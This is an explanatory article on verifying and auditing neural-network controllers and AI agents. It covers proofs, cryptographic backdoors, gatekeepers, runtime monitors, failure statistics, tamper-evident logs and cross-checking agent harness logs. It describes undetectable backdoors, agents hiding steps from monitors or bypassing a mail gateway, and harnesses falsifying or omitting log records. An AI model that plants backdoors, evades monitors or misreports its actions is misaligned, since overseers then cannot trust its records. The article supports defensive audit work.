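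Language models are transformers, networks built around attention, an operation that calculates how much each word should draw on every other. Verifiers struggle even with the small transformers in the competition, so some researchers try to understand how a transformer works first and then turn the explanation into a short proof.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied this to 151 tiny transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. The simplest way to prove a transformer's accuracy is to run it on every possible list, which takes about 17 million runs for lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. Someone who understands the network can make a proof that needs less computation. If the network's attention gives more weight to larger numbers, and the rest of the network copies the number with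 the most weight, the proof only has to bound how much more weight larger numbers get and how accurate the copying is. It can then cover huge groups of lists at once.

They wrote 102 proof strategies of different lengths. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy because they discarded more detail. At the same length, proofs based on a better understanding of the network guaranteed a higher accuracy. The main obstacle was what they call structureless noise, the many small irregularities in a network's weights that fit no explanation. A short proof has to assume that these add up in the worst possible way, and the resulting overestimate of their effect grows as the calculation passes through the network.

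Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, extended the method to small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof took roughly a third of the time needed to test every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, so an auditor could have tested them all. The method is therefore mainly of interest if it scales to larger networks, which nobody has yet shown. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy. An accuracy of 95% would be far too low for a brake, and the proof doesn't identify the inputs on which the network fails.

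### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A verifier may fail because the network is too large, but cryptography gives another reason to expect failures. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that lets whoever planted it change the network's answer by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems about backdoors.

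The first theorem concerns an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs. For any classifier, a dishonest developer can deliver a backdoored version, and no such auditor can find an input on which it differs from the honest version in feasible time. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of everyday computer security.

Under the second theorem, an auditor who has the weights and the training data also has no feasible test that can tell the honest network from the one with the backdoor. This theorem covers only certain simple networks, in which most of the weights are random and training adjusts the rest, and not deep networks trained in the usual way. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, one of them about high-dimensional lattices, are hard to solve.

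A valid certificate remains true under both theorems. A backdoor of this kind makes the network give different answers to inputs that are very close together, so a proof of robustness around an input rules out a backdoor there. But if an efficient verifier could regularly prove that honest networks of the second kind are robust, an auditor could tell them from backdoored ones, where the proof would fail, and this would contradict the theorem. An auditor must therefore expect "no answer" for those networks even when the developer is honest, and can't treat it as a sign of guilt.

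*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to disable a backdoor without finding it when the correct answers follow a sufficiently regular mathematical pattern, for instance when they are close to a linear function of the input. The correct answers in pedestrian recognition aren't known to follow such a pattern.

### The dispute over proofs for advanced AI

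Some researchers nevertheless regard proof as the best hope for controlling AI systems much more capable than people. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call it the only path to guaranteed control. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible. As with proof-carrying code, people can let an untrusted AI search for the proof and trust only the checker. They also expect AI to help extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

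*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases a safety guarantee on three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of a harmful event, and the world model may also express uncertainty.

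In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that formal verification will give strong protection against the major threats from AI in the near term. It works on symbol systems with fully specified rules. Physics, chemistry and biology have no comparably complete set of rules, and even with one, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. To prove that a new molecule can't cause an epidemic, for example, someone would need a model of human bodies and of how people meet, which a faster proof search wouldn't provide.

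The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues partly answers Dickson's objection, because it promises safety only relative to a model of the world. Engineers rely on such models when they certify bridges and aircraft, and they add margins for what the models leave out. The objection still applies where nobody can say how large the margin should be. For example, we know roughly how badly tyres grip on ice, but we have no comparable figure for what an AI agent with internet access might cause other people to do.

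Developments in 2025 and 2026 give some support to each side. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to speed up the work, and that now looks more plausible. A verifier called vibecheck came second among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, and Ladner and colleagues report that two people created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Auditors have more reason to demand certificates from a verifier that an AI wrote so quickly. On the other side, the sabotaged digit classifiers show that a proof can fail because it models the computer wrongly, even though a computer is far easier to model than a city street. Closed-loop verification is also still limited to about a thousand units.

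The two sides disagree more about general-purpose AI than about brakes. For a narrow controller with well-understood physics, people have already written the world model and the specification and completed the proofs. A chatbot or a general agent has neither a world model nor a specification, and more computing power won't produce them unless somebody first decides what the system must never do.

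### Proving a gatekeeper and leaving the network unproved

A developer can avoid proving anything about the network by placing a small conventional program between it and the machinery. The program passes on the network's safe commands and overrides unsafe ones. Engineers have protected aircraft and robots this way for decades. Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed at the British research agency ARIA, calls this component a gatekeeper and would use advanced AI to help build it.

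For the car, suppose the vehicle in front keeps a steady speed. Let $p$ be the gap, $v$ the closing speed, $B$ the braking that the car can always achieve and $\tau$ the time between commands. When the network asks for acceleration $a$, the gatekeeper works out whether the car would still have room to stop after obeying for one interval:

$$p - v\tau - \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 \;>\; \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2B}$$

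The left side is the gap that would remain, and the right side is the braking distance the car would then need. If the inequality holds, the gatekeeper passes the command on; otherwise it brakes at rate $B$. With a closing speed of 20 metres per second, $B$ at 5 metres per second squared and a command every tenth of a second, a request to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared passes only if the gap exceeds 42.8 metres.

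The proof is short. Suppose that the gap exceeds the stopping distance $v^2/2B$ at the start of an interval and that the car is still closing at the end of it. If the gatekeeper passes the command, the inequality ensures that the gap still exceeds the stopping distance at the end. If it brakes, the gap and the stopping distance both shrink by $v\tau - \tfrac{1}{2}B\tau^2$, so the gap remains larger. The car therefore never hits the one in front, whatever the network commands. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it still holds if a developer replaces the network or if the network contains a backdoor.

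The proof does rely on the plant and the sensors. If the car in front brakes sharply, the closing speed rises without any command from the network, so a real gatekeeper needs a stricter formula. It also needs a trustworthy measurement of the gap. If that measurement comes from a camera and another neural network, the auditor has to examine that network instead. The auditor must also confirm that no command can reach the brakes or the engine by another route. An overcautious gatekeeper may be safe but brake too often for the car to be useful.

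A gatekeeper can hold an AI agent to rules that a program can check directly, such as a spending limit or the permission in Zhao's email policy. It can't block harmful advice without a way to recognise harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a separate AI, with no goals of its own, that would estimate the probability that an action causes harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. The estimate would come from another learned network, so an auditor would have to find out how far to trust it.

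## Checking safety rules against a recorded run

The gatekeeper's proof assumes that the car measures the gap correctly and can always brake at rate $B$. The network's weights can't show whether either was true on a particular drive, but a trace of the drive might. Checking a trace against a precise rule is called runtime verification. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) distinguishes online monitoring, which checks a system while it runs, from offline monitoring, which checks recorded runs. An auditor working from a delivered log is doing offline monitoring.

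Checking whether one recorded run followed the safety rules is much easier than proving that every possible run will. A monitor also doesn't need a model of the system, so an auditor can use one on a car whose network is too large to verify or whose developer withholds the weights.

### From a rule to a monitor

Take the rule that whenever an obstacle is nearer than 10 metres, braking starts within 0.3 seconds. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators for time to ordinary true-or-false statements:

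- $\mathbf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ holds now and at every later step.
- $\mathbf{F}\,p$ means that $p$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\mathbf{X}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at the next step.
- $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ means that $q$ holds at some point, and $p$ holds at every step before that.

If the car records a sample every 0.1 seconds, 0.3 seconds is three steps, and the rule becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{near} \rightarrow (\text{brake} \lor \mathbf{X}\,\text{brake} \lor \mathbf{XX}\,\text{brake} \lor \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{brake})\big).$$

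For events that don't arrive at regular steps, Bauer and colleagues also treat a timed logic, TLTL, though its monitors are harder to build.

A program can translate the formula automatically into a monitor, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads the samples. This rule needs five states. In the first, no braking is due. When an obstacle is near and the car isn't braking, the monitor moves to a state in which braking is due within three samples, then two, then one. Braking at any of these samples returns it to the first state. If the car still hasn't braked when the count runs out, the monitor enters a "violated" state and stays there. Here is an invented drive in which the car closes on an obstacle at 6 metres per second:

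| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Braking | Braking due within | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 10.4 | No | Not due | Inconclusive |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | No | 3 samples | Inconclusive |
| 0.2 | 9.2 | No | 2 samples | Inconclusive |
| 0.3 | 8.6 | No | 1 sample | Inconclusive |
| 0.4 | 8.0 | No | Overdue | False |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | Yes | Overdue | False |

The car brakes 0.4 seconds after the first sample below 10 metres, so it breaks the rule. The monitor reaches this verdict at 0.4 seconds, before the braking appears, because no later action can undo the violation. If the log stopped at 0.3 seconds, the verdict would be inconclusive, since the car could still have braked in time.

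### Verdicts on an unfinished run

LTL was made for runs that go on forever, but every log ends. Bauer and colleagues therefore give a formula $\varphi$ one of three values on a finite trace $u$, depending on the possible continuations $w$:

$$[u \models \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } uw \text{ satisfies } \varphi \text{ for every } w,\\ \text{false} & \text{if } uw \text{ satisfies } \varphi \text{ for no } w,\\ \text{inconclusive} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

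They argue that a monitor with only two values, compliant and in violation, would mislead. Suppose a rule says the car must not move until its sensors have passed a self-test. The rule is satisfied once the sensors pass while the car is standing still, and violated if the car moves first. While the car waits, neither has happened, so a two-valued monitor would have to choose too soon.

The braking rule is a safety property, which means that any violation shows up after a finite time. An auditor can use a log to refute the rule but not to prove it, because the car might still fail to brake for the next obstacle. If the auditor finds no violation, they can report only that the recorded run contains none.

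No log can refute a liveness property, because every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. For example, if the rule is "whenever an obstacle is near, the car eventually brakes", a car that hasn't braked for an hour might still brake in the next second. A log can confirm some liveness properties, such as "the self-test eventually passes", but it can't confirm the braking rule, because another obstacle may always appear. An auditor who finds "eventually" in a claim should ask for a deadline. The 0.3-second limit turns the braking rule into a safety property, which a log can refute.

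Monitors are programs and can have bugs. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) presents proofs about the three-valued logic, checked with the theorem prover Isabelle. It also proves the correctness of formula progression, a popular monitoring technique in which the monitor rewrites the rule after each sample into whatever the rest of the run must satisfy. These proofs cover the technique but not every tool that uses it, so an auditor should still test the tool on a few traces with known violations.

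### Sampling, clocks and missing variables

If the car had recorded the same drive only every 0.5 seconds, the log would show a gap of 10.4 metres and no braking at 0.0 seconds, then a gap of 7.4 metres and the brakes on at 0.5 seconds. The obstacle and the braking would first appear in the same entry, so the car would seem to have reacted at once.

An auditor can bound the timing error that sampling introduces. With a sample every $\delta$ seconds, an event may have happened up to $\delta$ before the entry that first shows it. If the log shows a delay of $d$, the true delay lies between $d-\delta$ and $d+\delta$. In the first log, the recorded delay of 0.4 seconds means a true delay of more than 0.3, so the violation is real. A recorded delay of 0.3 seconds would pass the monitor even though the true delay could be almost 0.4. In the log with samples every 0.5 seconds, a recorded delay of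 zero is compatible with a true delay of almost half a second, so the auditor can't tell from it whether the rule was broken. These bounds assume that no event began and ended between samples. A tap on the brakes lasting 0.05 seconds might leave no entry.

Clock errors add to the uncertainty. If the brakes have their own clock and it is 0.2 seconds behind, braking that starts at 0.5 seconds is logged at 0.3, and the log doesn't show the violation. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) extends three-valued monitoring to LTrL, a temporal logic for rules about the order of events in systems whose parts run at the same time, but checking a deadline in seconds still requires clocks that agree.

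Some logs, such as the one UN Regulation 157 requires, lack the necessary variables, so an auditor could not use them to check this rule at any sampling rate. An audit requirement should therefore set out the variables, the sampling rate and the largest permitted clock error before the developer builds the recorder. For the braking rule, it might specify that the gap and the brake pressure be recorded every 0.02 seconds, with clocks that agree to within 0.01 seconds.

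### Recording each check

A system can also record its own checks. An invariant is a condition that must hold at every point of every run, such as the gap being larger than the stopping distance. Each entry in an invariant trace records which invariant the system checked, when it checked it, the values it used, and the result.

An entry from the gatekeeper in the previous section might record a gap of 43.0 metres, a closing speed of 20 metres per second and a request to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. It would also record that the car would have 40.99 metres left after one interval and need 40.80 to stop, and that the gatekeeper passed the command. The auditor can redo this arithmetic, and would find a bug if the gatekeeper had passed the same command at a gap of 42.5 metres, because only 40.49 metres would remain.

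The auditor can use a raw log of gaps and speeds to calculate what the gatekeeper should have decided, but cannot tell from it which values the gatekeeper used. It may have used a measurement that was half a second old. An invariant trace exposes that mistake and shows whether the check happened before the command reached the engine. But the trace covers only the invariants the developer chose, while an auditor can test a raw log against a rule nobody had thought of when the car was built, so both are worth requesting. Neither helps if the sensor reports 43 metres when the gap is 30, or if entries are missing.

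### Checking whether the proof applied to the run

Closed-loop verification proves that a model of the controller and its surroundings is safe. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive a monitor from such a model. An auditor can then apply the monitor to a log to check whether the actual run fitted the model.

Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank can hold $m$ litres and now holds $x$. At least every $\varepsilon$ seconds, a controller chooses a flow $f$ in litres per second, which is negative when the tank drains. The model permits any flow that satisfies

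$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon},$$

so the tank can't overflow before the next decision. A theorem prover can confirm that a tank that follows this model stays between 0 and $m$ forever.

The obvious thing to monitor is the water level, but once it exceeds $m$, the tank has already overflowed. ModelPlex instead takes each pair of successive samples and tests whether any run of the model could lead from the first to the second. Answering this directly would mean solving differential equations and trying out many possible choices while the system runs. The theorem prover does that work beforehand and reduces the question to arithmetic. If the level was $x$ at one sample and $x^+$ at the next, $t$ seconds later, the monitor checks the limits on $f$ and also that

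$$x^+ = x + ft, \qquad x \ge 0, \qquad x^+ \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le t \le \varepsilon.$$

The prover also supplies a proof that every pair of samples that passes this test fits the model.

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and the controller must decide every 2 seconds. A log might reveal three different faults:

- The tank holds 9 litres and the controller chooses a flow of 0.8. The limit is 0.5, so the controller has left the verified model.
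- The tank holds 5 litres, and after 2 seconds at a flow of 0.5 it holds 6.4 instead of 6. The controller obeyed the model but the water didn't, perhaps because a valve leaks.
- Three seconds pass between decisions, so the controller ran late.

The tank hasn't overflowed yet in any of these cases, so a monitor that checked only the level would have found nothing wrong. The same method works for the car. If the proof assumes braking of 5 metres per second squared, half a second of braking should reduce the closing speed by 2.5 metres per second. If the log shows a reduction of only 1.5 metres per second, the auditor can conclude that the proof didn't apply on that road.

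No model is perfect, which Mitsch and Platzer call "an annoying fact of physics," and measurements never match one exactly. The monitor therefore has to allow enough slack to avoid false alarms, but not so much that it misses real deviations. The samples also don't show what happened between them. Any guarantee about those moments needs a limit on how far the real system can stray from the model, and someone has to justify that limit.

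To run such a monitor offline, the auditor needs a log of every variable the model changes. For the tank, these are the flow, the level and the time. The program that evaluates the formula could still contain a mistake. To address this, *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the proofs from the model to the executable controller and its monitors, and tries the result on ordinary robot hardware.

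### Switching to a simpler controller

A monitor inside the car can also intervene. In the simplex design, engineers pair a complicated controller, such as a neural network, with a simple, verified one. The network controls the car until the monitor fires, and then the simple controller takes over. The gatekeeper is a small example in which the simple controller only brakes.

The monitor has to fire while the simple controller can still prevent harm, so Mitsch and Platzer add two monitors. One compares each command with the verified model before the command reaches the machinery. The other checks whether the next state could be unsafe if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount.

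An auditor should ask for a record of every switch from the network to the simple controller. If the simple controller takes control a hundred times a day, either the network often attempts things that nobody has verified or the model describes the road poorly. The record should also show what happened after each switch, since the simple controller may depend on the assumption that has just failed, as when the monitor fires because the road is icy and the simple controller has to brake on the same ice.

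### How much a failure-free record proves

Suppose the log is accurate and complete and contains no failures. If the system fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This drops to 5% when $\lambda n$ is about 3. After $n$ hours without a failure, an auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

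$$\frac{3}{n}\ \text{per hour}.$$

At this level of confidence, a thousand clean hours rule out a failure rate above about one per 333 hours. To support a claim of one failure per billion hours, the auditor would need about three billion clean hours, or 34 years of continuous operation by ten thousand machines.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached much the same conclusion. In their example, ten thousand copies of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would have to run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also found that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

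Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, this would have meant fixing 23 bugs, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years. The second is to rely on redundancy, such as the backup in the simplex design. The failure rates of the network and its backup can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. If each fails once in 10,000 hours, they would then hardly ever fail together. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

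For road deaths, the amount of evidence needed is large but not absurd. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its baseline. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If deaths occur, measuring a rate of that size to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles.

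Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles in five American cities by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. In its announcement, Waymo doesn't give a separate death rate or say whether any crashes were fatal, so its results can't be compared with RAND's figure.

The evidence on injuries is stronger because injuries are more common. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. But analysts have pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The 3/n rule assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. After a software update, the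 earlier miles count only if the auditor has reason to believe the update made nothing worse.

A contributor to the 2025 mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that RAND's method considers only a car's mileage. Nobody would build such a car without precautions that already justify some confidence, so the contributor asks how much the driving adds. Taking that prior confidence into account can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor starts out 90% confident that a system fails only once per billion hours, and thinks there is a 10% chance that a flaw makes it fail once per million. Three million hours without a failure would raise the auditor's confidence in the lower rate to over 99%, with a thousandth of the testing that the 3/n rule requires. However, this calculation leaves out less serious flaws. A system that fails once per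 100 million hours has a 97% chance of passing the same test, so the auditor needs other evidence, such as a proof, to rule out such a flaw.

### Rules for AI agents

Temporal logic also works for many rules about AI agents, because an agent's tool calls have names and parameters that a program can read. For the email policy in Zhao's example, a monitor can check that the matching permission came before each delivery and report a violation if it didn't. It can check a run against a list of forbidden commands just as easily.

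Other rules are hard to formalise because the log doesn't record what they depend on, such as whether the agent misled the user, went beyond what the user intended or tried to undermine its own supervision. A second language model can label suspicious steps in the log, and the developer can then apply a formal rule to the labels, but labelling errors can make the result wrong.

The auditor then needs to know the labelling model's detection rate (the share of real violations it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless steps it flags). Violations are usually rare, so even a model with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more harmless steps than violations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a log has a million steps, of which 100 are violations, and that the model has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will flag 95 violations and about 10,000 harmless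 steps. An auditor with time to read 500 of the flagged steps, chosen at random, would find about five violations.

A developer can estimate the detection rate by planting known violations in the log. By the 3/n rule, if the labelling model catches all 300 planted violations, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of violations like those. It may still miss many violations of a kind that nobody thought to plant. The estimate also leaves out steps that never reach the labelling model, such as those that agents could have hidden through the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring system.

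## Testing whether a log is authentic and complete

A monitor can apply a rule correctly to a log and still be wrong about the run if someone edited the log or if the log never contained the event that mattered. The car's developer could change "not braking" to "braking" in the entry at 0.4 seconds, which would destroy the log's integrity. It could also build a recorder that skips some drives, which would make the log incomplete without altering any entry. An auditor has to test for these faults separately, because cryptography is very good at exposing edits but nearly useless for exposing omissions.

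Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs but not protection against tampering. Futurium's *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* words the outsider's question about a log as "can I believe this one without believing you".

### Exposing edits

The simplest protection is a hash chain. The recorder computes a hash for each entry $e_i$ from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

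$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, e_i)$$

Changing entry 500 of a thousand changes its hash and every hash after it, so an auditor who recomputes the chain finds that the stored hashes don't match from entry 500 onwards. But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also replace those hashes with recomputed ones, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second and makes the altered chain as consistent as the original.

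The recorder can also sign each entry with a secret key. The auditor uses the matching public key to check that someone with the secret key signed that exact entry. A repair shop without the secret key can't forge a signature, but the developer usually has the key and can sign false entries. Signing entries separately also doesn't reveal deletions, because the remaining signatures stay valid. A signed chain reveals deletions from the middle of the log but not from the end.

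An auditor can detect tampering by the developer only if somebody else holds a checkpoint, which is a dated copy of the log's latest hash. The developer might send one to a regulator every hour. A checkpoint is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the log's content, but once it is sent, the developer can't change any entry it covers without the auditor noticing. The developer can still change later entries until the next checkpoint, so if a car crashes at 14:20 and that checkpoint is due at 15:00, the developer has forty minutes to rewrite the record of the crash. A developer could also keep two versions of the log and send checkpoints of one to the regulator and of the other to an insurer. Each version would pass the auditor's check on its own, so the two recipients should compare their checkpoints.

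Checking one entry against a checkpoint of a hash chain may require recomputing a very long stretch of the chain. A Merkle tree avoids this. The recorder hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root. In a log of eight entries, a developer can prove that entry 3 belongs to the log by supplying three hashes: that of entry 4, the one that covers entries 1 and 2, and the one that covers entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, hashes the result together with each of these in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the root. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) entries, the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

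A developer can also use a similarly short list of hashes to prove that a later root covers everything an earlier root covered, unchanged and in the same order. Neither proof requires the auditor to see the other entries, which helps when they contain customer data. However, a proof that one entry is in the log can't show that a different kind of entry is absent, so the auditor still has to read all of an ordinary log to confirm that it records no collision.

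| Protection | What an auditor can detect | Who can still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with no outside copy | Partial or careless edits | Anyone who can rewrite the whole file |
| Signature on each entry | Entries that somebody without the key forged or changed | The key holder, and anyone who deletes whole entries |
| Signed hash chain with no outside checkpoint | Forgeries, changes, and deletions from the middle | The key holder, and anyone who removes the last entries |
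| Hash chain or Merkle tree with a checkpoint held by another party | Any later change to the entries that the checkpoint covers | The developer before the checkpoint, or the developer and the checkpoint's holder together |

The auditor should get the public key and the checkpoints from somebody other than the developer. If they come in the same package as the log, the developer could have produced all three shortly before the audit. Even if every check passes, the result shows only that nobody changed the entries after the checkpoint. An unchanged entry may still contain a faulty sensor reading. Hardware attestation, which a later section explains, can add evidence of which program wrote the entry.

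### Why no signature reveals a missing event

Zhao uses two possible histories to prove that an audited party's own log can never support a claim by itself. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the second, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures and checkpoints make no difference, because the unlogged email changes neither the signed entries nor their hashes.

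To support the claim, the auditor therefore needs evidence that would have exposed any violation. This usually comes from a record that the agent doesn't write and that must capture every relevant action, such as a mail gateway's log. The auditor checks each log for emails that are missing from the other. An email that appears only in the gateway's log may be one that the agent's log omits, and an email that appears only in the agent's log may never have been sent. For the car, an auditor could compare the distance covered by the drive logs with the odometer readings that a garage recorded at two inspections. If the odometer advanced by 12,000 kilometres and the logs cover 11,400, some drives are missing.

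Zhao's proof assumes that the independent record is accurate and beyond the audited party's control. In the email example, the firm's identity team runs the server that issues permissions and its IT department runs the gateway. This protects an auditor against a faulty agent or the team that operates it, but not against management that has decided to deceive the auditor. The second record is also necessary but not sufficient, since an agent might find a way to send email that bypasses the gateway.

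### The email case in five states

Zhao returns to the claim that, in March, every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment had the permission that policy P-7 requires. Zhao then uses five situations to show how the verdict depends on the evidence.

1. The auditor has only the agent's configuration. It lets the agent write to any address, although the agent's task involves a single outside lawyer, and it includes an approval step. The March claim is undecidable because a configuration doesn't record any emails.

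2. Three records agree about an email of 4 March. The server logged a user's permission at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient is the same in all three, and the gateway's own hash of the attachment matches. This email complied with P-7. The March claim remains undecidable until the auditor has matched every other delivery too.

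3. For the email of 6 March, discussed earlier, the user's confirmation in the chat window doesn't replace the missing permission. The March claim is contradicted, provided the server's log is complete.

4. The agent's entry for another email names no permission and lacks the reference number that links the three logs. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour. The verdict on this email is undecidable.

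5. The agent's log is signed and chained, and every check on it succeeds. It contains three emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The server has no permission for the fourth. The verdict on that email is still undecidable, because a person may have used the same account, in which case the email is outside the claim.

In the fifth state, a valid signature is of little help to the auditor. No outside party held a checkpoint, so the firm could have removed an entry and rebuilt the chain. Or the agent may have sent the email by a route that its log doesn't cover. A record of which program connected to the gateway would show who sent it, and the auditor should ask the firm to keep one in future.

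Current draft standards don't always require the fields that this method needs. According to Zhao, a September 2026 draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, requires tamper-evident audit records for agents. Its seven minimum fields include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields couldn't show that a permission covered a particular email.

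### Comparing an agent's log with a second record

Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain detected none of 28 falsehoods. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that carry out an AI agent's tool calls and usually write its log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming harness, and then modified aider to write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain was valid every time, as expected, because nobody changed the entries after aider wrote them. The researchers found all 28 falsehoods by comparing aider's log with a ledger they had kept outside the harness.

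This result follows from how a hash chain works, so it is more a demonstration than a discovery. Dai and colleagues found a more worrying problem in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that they ran exactly as released. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, requests a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, the logs of 19 of the 28 runs in one set were missing replies. Everything in those logs was true, and nothing in them suggested a gap. Dai and colleagues also used a language model to examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. They found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework, and a model from another company reached the same conclusion.

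Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. The researchers made one small change to each of 115 logs and asked readers whether somebody had altered them. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the untouched ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the untouched ones.

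A harness has to communicate with the model and act on the computer, so the outside ledger covers both. Separate software logs every request and reply, every program that starts and every file that changes. A script then splits the harness's log into short units and reports any that appear in only one of the two records, ignoring some text that the harness legitimately writes itself.

In the fairest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before making the runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented content in the 84 untouched logs. It reported missing content in 15 of those logs, but these were real gaps of the kind just described. In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exemptions chosen in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 untouched logs. That number fell to one only after the researchers had read the logs and added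 exemptions.

They also tried to defeat their own method. A model that knew the rules found that it could repeat a genuine sentence from the log without being caught, and a one-line fix stopped this. In a harder test, a modified harness changed a failed software test into a passed one before either the model or the log received the result, so the record of messages and the log contained the same false result. But the ledger had separately recorded the signal that the test program gives the computer when it fails, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed. An auditor should therefore ask for a record of effects as well as messages.

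The method still depends on whoever keeps the ledger. For one set of runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls, and every byte matched. A firm that rents its model from another company can offer an auditor this check, but a frontier developer that runs its own models can't, because it is the provider. The experiments were also small, with five harnesses and tasks that lasted at most seven minutes.

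### Grading an audit by its weakest part

An audit's independence depends only partly on the independence of its record. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading every audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three scales and taking the lowest as the overall grade.

| Grade | Who appoints the auditor | What software the auditor and the audited system share | How somebody recorded the evidence |
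|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operators, or the agent, review themselves | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Provider's logs, which the agent can't edit but the provider can |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited organisation pays | At most a cloud provider | Signed entries in a Merkle tree whose roots an outside party holds |
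| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, with enforceable rights of access | No AI component, and the auditor obtains the data independently | Records produced inside attested hardware |

The scale for shared software is there because auditors increasingly use AI themselves. If two reviewers each miss a proportion $p$ of faults and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both miss the same fault is

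$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If each reviewer misses a fraction $p$ = 10% of faults, both miss 1% when their misses are unrelated and 10% when their misses always coincide, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families contributed only about as much information as two independent judges would. This implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges, so two such reviewers would both miss about 5% of faults. Adding more AI reviewers of the same kind helps little, whereas a simple program that checks invoices against orders doesn't miss faults for the same reasons they do.

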